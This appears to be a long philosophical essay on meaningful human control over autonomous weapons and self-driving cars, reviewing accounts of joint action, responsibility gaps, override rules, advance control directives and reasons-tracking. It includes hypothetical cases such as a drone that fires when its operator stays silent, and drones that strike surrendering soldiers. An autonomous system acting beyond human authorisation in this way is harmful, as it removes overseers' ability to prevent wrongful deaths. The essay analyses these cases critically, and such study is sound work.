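A person and a machine can control the same process at the same time. When a car drifts, a lane-keeping assistant turns the steering wheel while the driver is still holding it. The steering wheel follows the stronger force, so the driver can override the assistant if its motor is weak enough. The driver cannot override anti-lock brakes, which release a locking wheel however hard the driver presses the pedal.

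Control can also pass back and forth. On a motorway, software may steer until the driver takes the wheel or until it meets conditions it can't handle. The driver can usually take over whenever she likes, but the software can hand control back when she isn't ready, and she can't refuse it. Since drivers regain awareness slowly, nobody may be in effective control for a while.

In the third arrangement, many people each control one stage. Designers choose the training images, testers approve the system, a commander picks the place, and an operator watches. People at the earlier stages limit what those at the later ones can do. If the designers left out a pause button, the commander can order the operator to abort but not to pause. The operator can't change what the software has learned and can only refuse to use it. A tester can block a weapon's release but probably can't recall a weapon already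 in flight.

### Whether a machine can be a partner

Two people carrying a table are doing something together, while two strangers who happen to walk the same way are not. Philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that the first pair has a collective intention. Marco Mattei argues in *Joint Guidance* that such an intention isn't enough. He imagines two climbers, Alice and Bob, who have linked their harnesses and agreed to lean back over a cliff on the count of three. At "three" both faint from fear, slump into the right position and descend in perfect time. They had the intention and got the result, but neither was in control. The case is a joint version of the operator whose trembling hand knocks the launch switch.

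Mattei concludes that a joint action must come from a capacity to guide it together. Individuals have this capacity but can exercise it only as members of a group. It has two parts:

- **Task co-representation.** Each person has a plan of movement that includes the partner's part as well as her own. One carrier slows down when the other reaches an obstacle, without either of them speaking.
- **A sense of commitment.** Each notices that the other is relying on her, and this strengthens her drive to do her part.

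Some of the evidence for co-representation comes from a reaction-time experiment. People respond faster when a signal appears on the same side as the hand they must use, even when its position is irrelevant to the task. When Sebanz and colleagues split this task between two people, each responding to only one signal, mismatched positions still slowed them down. Mattei takes this as proof that each person also represented what the other had to do.

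Mattei doesn't discuss machines when he sets out these two parts, but neither requires much sophistication. Marmosets show the same reaction-time effect, and he says the sense of commitment can work without promises or deliberation, even in infants and animals. A robot that predicts its partner's movements and adjusts to them might therefore have something like co-representation. A simple lane-keeping assistant lacks this if it can't tell a driver who is drifting from one who is steering around a pothole. Co-representation must also be mutual, so a driver who is wrong about what the assistant will do isn't guiding the car jointly with it.

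Commitment is harder to build. Engineers could program a robot to keep hold of the table while someone is relying on it. Whether the robot would then have a sense of commitment depends on whether such a sense is defined only by its effects or also requires the robot to care about letting its partner down. Designers can improve cooperation without settling this. A drone that showed its operator each likely target thirty seconds ahead, and waited if she was looking elsewhere, would come closer to joint guidance than one that shows a red frame for four seconds.

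### The human as the principal

People and machines might also collaborate on less equal terms. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) classifies agents by what they can do. An automated car can pursue a goal, adapt to its surroundings, follow rules and defer to someone who can stop it or take over. But it can't understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct, an ability Nyholm requires of a responsible agent. He thinks it resembles a small child in these respects.

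Nyholm also asks who started the activity. A child playing while its parents watch is acting on its own, but a child raking leaves on a parent's instructions is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. Nyholm would hold the adult responsible rather than the child. He thinks an officer who sends out a military robot is in a similar position to the adult, because the officer sets the robot's goals and supervises it.

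It can be harder to decide which human is the principal. In May 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Three months earlier, Google had accepted some of the responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus. Both responses can make sense on Nyholm's account, since Tesla's customer was supposed to supervise the driving, while Google's own engineers monitored and updated its car. When a company keeps updating a car that a private owner uses, the owner sets the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm leaves open how the two should divide responsibility, but he suggests asking who can start or stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works.

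The comparison with the robbery is weakest where it relies on supervision. The adult can grab the gun before the child fires. In one of Nyholm's military cases, the commanders supervise a robot by discontinuing it if it doesn't serve their goals, but they may do this only after it has destroyed several minibuses. They may well be responsible because they sent the robot, but they didn't control those strikes. Tesla also assumed that a driver could supervise well enough to take over in time, but research on inattentive drivers makes this doubtful.

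Nyholm anticipates part of this objection. He argues that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomizing algorithm is responsible for the harm, even though she can't predict it. But he accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of advanced robots and could no longer stop them.

### Shared autonomy as care

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, thinks asking who has control misses part of what matters. He starts from the ethics of care, a feminist tradition based on people's dependence on one another. To judge a team of people and machines, he asks whether anyone notices the needs of those affected, how the system changes who depends on whom, and whether those affected can get an answer from someone.

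On this view, an AI system should be a "care prosthesis" that extends people's ability to look after others. Software that alerts a driver to a cyclist in the blind spot is one example. Another is a small robot used in autism therapy, where the therapist writes the script, stays in the room and ends each session with practice between people. Parks contrasts such systems with companion robots sold as friends, which may take the place of human company.

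Parks proposes testing such a system by imagining the AI removed. If the caring relationship could continue, though more slowly or less precisely, the AI was supporting it; otherwise, the AI was beginning to replace it. Lane-keeping passes easily, but missile defence would probably fail, because no crew could intercept a salvo by hand. The people in the town it protects would still be right to want it, so the test is better at finding dependence than at showing whether the dependence is bad.

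Parks's demand for accountability is more useful for weapons. He wants every action that affects someone's life to have a person or institution behind it who can explain it, apologize and make amends. Parks thinks the Uber crash in Tempe failed to meet this demand because responsibility was spread over engineers, safety operators and regulators, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. He also says that nobody was in a position to recognize Elaine Herzberg's need and respond competently. That seems too strong, since the NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have helped.

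### Miller on joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) defines control in a way that lets machines have it. Something is a controlling agent if it meets five conditions:

1. It causes another thing to act, as when software fires a gun.
2. It processes data and uses them in doing so.
3. It selects one of several options according to the circumstances.
4. It uses feedback to monitor and correct what the controlled thing does.
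5. On key tasks, it acts with some independence from other controlling agents.

A billiard ball that knocks another forward meets only the first condition, but the software of the drone over the country road arguably meets all five. Miller calls control that meets all five machine control. Human control also requires understanding one's control and its moral significance, being able to do otherwise, and responding to moral reasons as moral reasons. Fischer did not require the learner in the dual-control car to be able to do otherwise.

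Miller's account of collective responsibility is about what people do together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew examines close-up video and correctly concludes that he is, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They all have the same aim, and each has it because the others do. Each is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. Adding people therefore doesn't automatically reduce each person's share of the responsibility, though Miller allows that a subordinate may be less responsible and that commanders may deserve heavier punishment.

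Miller doubts that machines could replace the people in such a joint action. If one program identifies targets and another fires, the second depends on the first, but the first would identify targets even if nothing fired. Two machines that each pull a trigger only if the other has already done so would wait forever. Miller thinks one of them would have to control the other, whereas people can negotiate. But engineers could have both machines signal that they are ready and then fire at an agreed time, with either able to cancel until then, so that neither controls the other. Miller's stronger point is that machines don't choose their own ends or act for moral reasons, so even machines that coordinate well can't share the crew's responsibility.

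This is also his main reason for wanting to ban weapons that nobody can override after activation. He thinks the people who use lethal force must be able to understand and apply moral principles, and a machine can at best follow substitutes such as "fire only at armed figures in a certain uniform". He also sees no good reason to build a weapon without an override when one with an override is possible. Where a weapon that needs approval for each attack would do the job, he prefers it. Otherwise he would permit three kinds of on-the-loop weapon in war, under strict conditions:

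- The weapon waits before each attack, and people have enough time and information to judge whether to override it.
- There are too many attackers for people to judge each one, but they can stop the whole engagement at any time. Miller's example is a warship under attack by a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians present.
- There is one attacker and too little time for an informed judgement, but failing to stop it would kill a great many civilians. A suicide bomber about to destroy part of a city might be such a case.

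The drone over the country road fits none of these. The operator had too little time to make an informed judgement, and letting a supply truck pass would not have caused a massacre.

The third kind of weapon creates a difficulty for Miller's ban. People can physically override it but can't make an informed judgement about whether to do so, so in practice it hardly differs from a weapon with no override. Miller justifies its use by the stakes and by the commanders' decision to deploy it, for which they are jointly responsible. In the same emergency, that reasoning would equally justify a weapon without an override. An override would still let someone switch off a weapon that was obviously malfunctioning, which is worth having, but that person wouldn't be judging the attack.

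### Control gaps and responsibility gaps

Miller thinks commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm it does. Institutions can close some of the remaining gaps by giving people roles with clear duties in advance. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define such a gap as a case where a machine or organization did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But people can have a reason to do only what they can do, so someone must be available to blame, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

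Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people think they see such gaps. Sometimes a harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame. In other cases the blame belongs to someone who acted earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is to blame for getting into the car. The engineers, manufacturers and regulators who make a machine's actions possible can be indirectly to blame in the same way. This idea is related to what other philosophers call tracing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject the argument that somebody must be to blame for a machine's act because a human who did the same would be. In their view, a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

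They argue that the real problem is a control gap, a mismatch between the control people have over a system and the control they ought to have. By their own definition, an agent, which may be a machine, an organization or a person, has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, while a careful driver dazzled by the sun may cause an accident without having a control gap.

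The people who make and regulate machines have a duty to close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do it:

- turn the agent into a moral agent, which is more realistic for a company than for a machine
- give operators meaningful human control, so that they understand the system and can correct it
- build in safety barriers, such as hard-coded limits
- restrict where and how people use the system, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas

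The first two increase control, while the last two reduce the risk, so that less control is needed.

Defenders of responsibility gaps can answer that something can be owed even when nobody is able to provide it, as when a bankrupt person still owes a debt. The relatives of the minibus passengers might likewise have a claim that someone answer for the deaths, even if no one can. Himmelreich's definition also avoids the alleged contradiction, because it requires only that nobody is responsible for what the machine did, though a person who had done it would have been. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the comparison with a person is irrelevant, but the comparison with a child may help Sparrow. One reason for an army not to send young children to choose targets is that nobody could blame the children.

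Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that a gap can also be a matter of degree. An engineer who skipped a test may deserve some blame, but much less than a pilot who knowingly bombed the minibus. The philosopher Christian List warns that the responsibility of all the humans involved may add up to less than a person would have borne for the same act. Finding someone who is indirectly to blame doesn't resolve that worry. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that a bad result doesn't require a fixed amount of blame, and the case of the dazzled driver supports this reply.

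Nyholm describes John Danaher's "retribution gap", which is harder to argue away because it concerns what people want. After a machine kills someone, people may want to punish somebody even when nobody deserves it. An army might then punish the operator because she is the easiest person to find.

The idea of a control gap is more useful to an army preparing to use a weapon, because the army can look for a gap and close it before anyone dies. But the army has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, but they don't give a figure. They would have to call the deaths an accident if an army met a reasonable standard and the drone still hit the minibus. The relatives could accept that nobody was at fault and still object to a war fought in a way that makes such accidents likely.

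### Two checks that are worse than one

An army that discovers a control gap may add another reviewer, but this can let more errors through if each reviewer is less careful because the other is there. Suppose a target list contains 100 errors and one attentive reviewer misses 30. With two reviewers, each catches only 40% of the errors they check. If their misses are independent, the first misses 60 errors and the second misses 60% of those, so 36 get through.

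| Arrangement | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 30 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% | 9 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 40% | 36 |
| Software that catches 50%, then a reviewer who catches 40% of the rest | 30 |

Two reviewers do better than one attentive reviewer only if each catches more than about 45% of the errors. In the last row, the software finds half of the errors, but the reviewer relaxes so much that the army gains nothing from buying it.

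These figures are invented, and assuming that errors are independent may make the pairs look better than they are. Errors that are hard for one person to see are often hard for another. If both reviewers read the same software-generated summary, they may miss nearly the same errors. Two people who each catch 70% of errors could then let almost 30% through.

Mattei's account suggests one reason why people might relax. The sense of commitment depends on noticing that someone is relying on you, and a second reviewer can make that less obvious. An army could give each reviewer a separate question, with one checking the target's identity and the other looking for civilians nearby. It could also have them record their answers before they see each other's. Because the number of checks doesn't show how well they work, it could plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

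### Whether design can replace control in use

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operator to authorize a strike. With three seconds left, she is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful human control. People made important decisions at three stages of the weapon's life cycle:

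- **Design and development.** Developers set the limits of the system's behaviour and how it should respond to unexpected events.
- **Operational planning.** Planners decide whether to use the weapon in a particular environment. At sea or in a desert, it may endanger far fewer civilians than in a city.
- **Tactical use.** Operators supervise attacks, but earlier decisions affect how well they can do so. An operator might respond differently to "95% likely to be an enemy" than to "5% likely not to be".

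Trabucco doesn't claim that these stages together amount to meaningful human control. She criticizes Article 36's requirement that a person start each attack with a positive action, because it would remove much of the advantage of autonomy. She also argues that accountability after an attack doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. But the people who build and deploy the weapon may take more care if they know they will have to answer for the result.

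Her example shows how much a designer can control. The drone asked for permission, but its designer had set it to treat silence as a yes, so it worked under a veto rule. The operator had seconds to deal with the consequences of a choice the designer had months to think about.

However, designers mostly control how a machine responds to general kinds of situation. They can make a drone reject vehicles with side windows or stay within a certain area, but they can't know that a particular truck will have picked up wounded people. Design can therefore replace a fail-safe operator where the likely errors are known and the surroundings change little, as may be the case around a warship far from civilian traffic. It is a poor substitute on a road where the important facts appear only after launch. If a person is supposed to decide on each death, designers can't do so in advance for people they know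 nothing about.

Control can also be lost between the stages. Suppose a tester discovers that the software mistakes minibuses for trucks at dusk and records this on page 212 of a report. The commander reads only the summary and launches the drone at dusk. The operator sees a red frame and assumes that the testers have dealt with such mistakes. Although each of them controlled one stage, nobody controlled the combination that killed the minibus passengers. The designers could have built the tester's warning into the drone, so that it would not launch at dusk until the commander confirmed that he had read the warning.

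## Control through intentions, plans and orders

An officer who sends a drone over a road and then goes to bed leaves the rest to its designers, testers and operator. He still has control "in the intentional order" if the drone does what he planned. This phrase is a convenient label, not a standard term in philosophy.

People control most of their own movements through intentions, without guiding the details. A woman who signs a birthday card intends to write her name but doesn't know which muscles she uses. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats an action as under a person's control when a high-level state of mind, such as an intention, makes the difference to whether she performs it. The exact state of her neurons is too fine-grained to make that difference. Without the intention she would not have signed, whereas slightly different neural firing would probably have produced the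 same signature. An officer can likewise control a strike without controlling the angle of the drone's fins. It is harder to say how much of the strike his intention has to determine.

### Three levels of intention

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, distinguish three levels at which people plan and control what they do, updating a model Pacherie proposed about ten years earlier. In forming a *distal* intention, a person settles on a goal and a plan for later. With a *proximal* intention, the person fits the plan to the current situation and starts the action. A *motor* intention shapes the movement itself, mostly automatically. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) illustrates the proximal and motor levels with someone who picks out a particular pen and grabs it. The table extends the example to the birthday card and to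 an attack.

| Level | Signing a card | Attack on the road | What control at this level corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Decide at breakfast to sign it before the evening post | Decide to cut off supplies to the front | Actions that no longer serve the reasons for them |
| Proximal | Pick up the blue pen now | Strike this vehicle now | A poor fit between the plan and the scene |
| Motor | Close the fingers round the pen | Adjust the fins during the dive | Small errors of movement |

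Higher levels of intention shape the lower ones, so people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down. The philosopher Chiara Brozzo objected that motor intentions aren't genuine intentions, because people have only limited conscious access to them and can't check them directly against their other plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that higher-level intentions limit what the motor level can do, and that all three levels normally detect and correct errors during the action. By the same argument, a weapon's guidance software doesn't need to represent the purpose of an attack, as long as somebody at a higher level is still checking what it does.

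In Mylopoulos and Pacherie's model, a distal intention remains active after the action has begun, to ensure that side effects and changes of plan don't defeat the person's reasons for acting. If the woman learns, pen in hand, that the birthday was last month, she stops and thinks again. The philosopher Michael Bratman had held that a present intention replaces the earlier one when the time comes to act.

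### Which level a person must hold

Hardly anyone insists that a person control a weapon at the motor level, since homing missiles have steered themselves for decades. The dispute is about the proximal level. The officer on the country road intended to destroy trucks, but the software chose which vehicle to attack and when.

A person may not need to make the proximal decision if their distal intention is specific enough, as when an officer sends a missile against a particular bridge. An intention to destroy trucks on a road, by contrast, specifies only a type of target. If human control is meant to ensure that someone decides on each death, that person must either make the proximal decision or have a plan that already identifies the people the strike will kill. If it is meant to ensure that someone can answer for the strike, a distal intention may be enough, provided that the person could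 roughly foresee what the weapon would do within the limits they set.

However, the sleeping officer's intention doesn't play the full role that Mylopoulos and Pacherie give distal intentions. He formed the plan and the drone is carrying it out, but he isn't checking whether events still fit his reasons for it. Control in the intentional order can therefore be weak, when a system only carries out someone's plan, or strong, when that person also keeps reviewing the plan.

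People sometimes settle for the weak form in their own lives. A dieter may resolve, "When I order dinner, I will skip dessert." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such an if-then plan an implementation intention. Opening the menu can remind the dieter of her plan even if she has forgotten it all day. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report ample evidence that such plans help people reach their goals, but they add that the cue may never appear, or may trigger the action when something unforeseen has made it unwise.

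A drone's target profile is also an if-then plan. The drone can match the profile correctly and still make a wrong strike, for example if the truck it hits is carrying wounded people under a truce. A dieter with an if-then plan can change her mind at the table, but the drone will dive at its target unless somebody stops it.

### A soldier and a weapon with the same order

Armies have long used orders that leave details open. In a mission order, a commander states the purpose and desired result (the commander's intent) and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* contrasts this approach with the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt also quotes the Prussian general Moltke, who held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main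 force.

Suppose an officer wants to keep supplies from reaching the front and orders a lieutenant to destroy military trucks on a road until dark. At noon a bridge further along collapses, so the trucks can't reach the front anyway. The lieutenant can report this and ask whether to go on. If the trucks turn out to be evacuating a hospital, she holds fire because she knows the officer didn't mean those. If he tells her to burn a village as well, she can refuse. A drone with the same mission has only a description of a truck and the time of sunset, so it keeps attacking trucks after the bridge collapses, even if they are evacuating a hospital.

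Devitt notes that commanders have discretion to interpret their orders and depart from a plan, whereas an autonomous system can't choose to depart from its instructions or go beyond what people have authorized. The officer must therefore do the lieutenant's thinking before launch and write the bridge and the hospital into the drone's instructions. Devitt expects orders for machines to need far more options and decision paths than orders for people. Because the drone can't refuse a mistaken order, another person, perhaps a legal adviser who sees the target settings, needs the chance to refuse it first. If the officer can't foresee enough, he can shorten the mission or keep a radio link.

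A weapon that can't depart from its instructions gives an officer more control than a lieutenant does over whether his instructions are carried out, but less over whether they still serve his purpose. Soldiers sometimes misread their commander's intent, and some commit crimes he never wanted, such as taking revenge on a village. The weapon won't take revenge, but it also can't improve on its instructions.

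### Limits on place, time and target

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that limits set before launch can put even an out-of-the-loop weapon under meaningful human control. He calls the demand for direct control over each attack a "ban in disguise", because it would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

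His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or a tractor. The people who deploy such a weapon can narrow down what it might hit in several ways:

- **Hardware.** A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour can't attack later.
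- **Place and time.** They can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still in the field.
- **Target settings.** They can require several sensors to agree, add a camera, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never strike. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they may have to switch one sensor off.

Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. Wood holds that each vehicle the weapon attacks is a target because of what the soldier willed. If the weapon hits a bulldozer despite his precautions, Wood says the soldier still had meaningful control, because he knew of the risk and accepted it. Wood compares him to someone who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are shooting from, knowing that civilians might be inside.

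Wood requires the people who deploy the weapon to understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He rejects a further condition, called tracking, which would require the weapon itself to respond to the relevant moral reasons.

The argument is strongest when an officer wants to destroy everything of a certain type in a small area and all of it is a lawful target, because little target selection is then left to the weapon.

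Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but is using it with gross negligence. This is in tension with his demand for foresight and competence. If a blind shot counts as meaningfully controlled, the concept of meaningful control no longer helps to decide whether using a weapon is acceptable.

### Extending and offloading the will

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if it carries out what a person has already decided, and *will-offloading* if the person ends up deferring to it. His main example of a will-offloading system is decision-support software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets. An analyst may approve every strike, but she sees the recommendation first, and it influences her thinking afterwards. If she just defers to it, Wood says, she no longer has meaningful control. A person in the loop could then have less control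 than someone whose weapon is out of contact. The physicians who scored lower after reading flawed advice from ChatGPT lend this argument some support.

Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets up such software and tells analysts to act on its results seems to be doing the same thing as someone who sets the limits of a weapon. Wood replies that people who deploy a weapon have to think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits in advance, whereas an analyst comes in only after the software has produced its answer. But this reply doesn't address the senior officer, who may be extending his own will through analysts who have given up theirs.

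The person who deploys a weapon can also avoid thinking. Planning software might suggest a grid square and sensor settings, and an officer might accept both in a few seconds. The weapon would then carry out a decision he had barely considered. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision-support software undermines its users' judgement. So the distinction depends largely on how people use a system, and an army can't apply it by looking at the equipment alone.

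In *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci rejects the assumption that handing critical tasks to a machine must reduce control overall, and attributes that assumption to a flawed idea of control. In an invented case, an officer who steers a missile by hand in a high wind hits the intended bridge in 50 of 100 attempts, while guidance software hits it in 90. By Shepherd's measure, the officer has more control when the software steers, which supports Di Nucci's claim. The claim also fits his defence of Frankfurt's coasting driver.

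Delegating the choice of target is riskier than delegating how to attack a chosen one. An officer can specify which bridge to destroy and check afterwards whether it was destroyed. It is much harder to specify in advance which people it would be right to kill, and a mistaken killing can't be undone once it is discovered.

### Writing the decision down in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders do this thinking in an *advance control directive*, a document that governs what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. The directive is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems so slow that people's attention drifts, and swarms too large to supervise. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

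A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would run simulations that slow a fast system down or speed a slow one up, so that people can follow each step. The directive would describe the system's weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk and who is responsible for what. It also has to cover inaction, because an autonomous vessel might find a stranded boat that it can help only by revealing its own position.

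Other people could examine such a document before launch and refuse to approve it. It would be worth little if the commander had signed it based on incomplete or misleading information, which Devitt says also undermines a patient's directive.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence shows no link to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients can't easily imagine them beforehand. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to functions that planners understand. That seems reasonable for two of her examples, a robot that searches a tunnel for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable one ship.

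Limiting an autonomous weapon doesn't make the battlefield more predictable. If a patient's advance directive doesn't cover her situation, a relative or doctor can read it at the bedside and ask what she would have wanted. Nobody can do this with the orders given to a weapon that is out of contact. The patient is also deciding about her own body, while the people a weapon may kill have not consented.

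### A soldier who surrenders after launch

The main objection to all these proposals is that an intention fixed at launch may not cover what the weapon encounters later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike after activation, so the user can't determine in advance whom it will hit.

Suppose an officer launches an out-of-the-loop drone against armed soldiers on a ridge. Twenty-five minutes later, the soldiers put down their rifles and raise their hands. The officer never intended to kill people who had surrendered, but he instructed the drone to attack soldiers on the ridge, and they still fit that description.

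Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It applies whenever the attacker recognizes, or should recognize, that a person is out of combat. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) called recognizing surrender a profound and little-studied problem for autonomous weapons.

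Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that a surrendering soldier has to make his intention clear, so a weapon needn't read minds. He says machines can reliably recognize raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some platforms already can. The officer could therefore tell the drone not to strike anyone whose hands are up, and his original intention would then cover the surrender.

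Such an exception works only if the weapon can detect raised hands. Wood's own anti-tank weapon relies on radar, sound and vibration, so unless someone adds a camera, it would miss a white flag waved from a hatch. The exception also covers only the signals that somebody thought to include, and a man with two injured arms can't raise his hands.

An ordinary surrender is already difficult for an autonomous weapon to handle, and Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, describe a harder case. They imagine tanks in a desert that meet foot soldiers who have only rifles and no way to call for help. Umbrello and Wood count these soldiers as out of combat, even though they haven't surrendered, because they can't harm the tanks. If the tanks are escorting friendly infantry, the same soldiers are lawful targets, because they could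 kill someone. On this reading, a weapon would have to work out, when it arrived, who could harm whom. The reading is open to dispute, and Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to the objection that armies may lawfully attack a defenceless supply train far from the front.

Wood offers a legal defence for the officer. Courts judge an attacker on the information reasonably available when he made his decision, so they don't expect a pilot to recognize a wounded man whom an infantryman in the trench would notice. At launch, the officer had no sign of a surrender. Yet if launch is the only decision that counts, an officer who cuts his radio link may have less to answer for than one who keeps watching. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the officer who cut the link should have kept it, or whether he knew that the soldiers on the ridge were close to giving up.

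Wood's best reply is that people fully control only the actions and processes they set in motion, not the outcomes. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. If a man surrenders after a gunner has fired a shell at him, few people would conclude that the gunner had no control over the gun. Wood adds that precautions will probably have to increase with the time and distance between a weapon's release and its impact.

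He is right that the drone and the shell face the same kind of problem, but the time each takes to strike matters a great deal. Suppose the soldiers on the ridge have a 1 in 1,000 chance of surrendering in any given minute. A shell that flies for half a minute has about a 0.05% chance of arriving after they have surrendered. The chance is about 4% for a drone that strikes after forty minutes and about 42% for one that strikes after nine hours.

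The drone could still spare surrendering soldiers whom a shell would have killed, if it reliably recognized raised hands and broke off its dive. If it can't do this, an officer who sends it on a long mission against people controls what type of target it attacks, but not whether it attacks people who have stopped fighting by the time it reaches them. To control that as well, he needs a way to recall the drone and an observer who can tell him when to do so.

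## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control, given by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, sets two conditions. A system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons (*tracking*), and it must be possible to trace that behaviour to at least one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it (*tracing*). If a drone sent to attack soldiers on a ridge attacks them after they surrender, it fails the tracking condition even if it follows its orders exactly, because the surrender removed the reason for attacking.

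### The two parts of guidance control

Both conditions come from a theory about people. In 1998 Fischer and Ravizza set out what control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. Their guidance control doesn't include the power to make things go otherwise, which is why the learner in the dual-control car can have it. It has two parts:

- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The person acts from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognize a strong reason for or against the action and to act on it.
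- **Ownership.** The mechanism is her own, because she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and she has good evidence for believing this.

A man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could safely help. He knows he ought to go out, but fear keeps him indoors. He has an excuse, because the mechanism behind his behaviour hardly responds to reasons. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons competently but lack ownership of the mechanism that does so, since someone else put it there. By contrast, a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it and knew it was random.

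Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, much as a coin is part of the mechanism when someone decides by tossing it. They can do so because Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory they draw on, are *compatibilists*, who hold that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza tie responsibility to how the deciding process works, and a machine can be part of that process. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine might always destroy it.

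### How tracking works

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the first part to machines by borrowing an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the truth, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. In one example, a woman watching a Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. She returns, sees Federer serving at match point, and switches off, convinced that he is this year's champion. The match then resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

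The same test applies to a weapon's sensors. The system should report children at the target when they are there, and only then. A high rate of correct reports isn't enough to pass. If civilians are present in 10 of 1,000 attacks, software that always reports "no civilians" is right 99% of the time but doesn't track civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

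Tracking also requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons as well as to facts. It must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", so an untested drone wouldn't meet this requirement even if it happened to behave well.

This condition is stricter than the one Fischer and Ravizza set for people, because it concerns what a machine actually does, whereas theirs requires only a capacity to respond to reasons. A driver who notices a cyclist and cuts in front of her anyway can still have guidance control, because he could recognize the reason to wait and would have acted on it in other circumstances. A drone that detected children and dived anyway would hardly be under control just because it would have turned away in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will respond perfectly and that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each use. They expect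 a care robot to respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should.

### How tracing works

Tracing assigns responsibility to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver who is to blame for getting into the car. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

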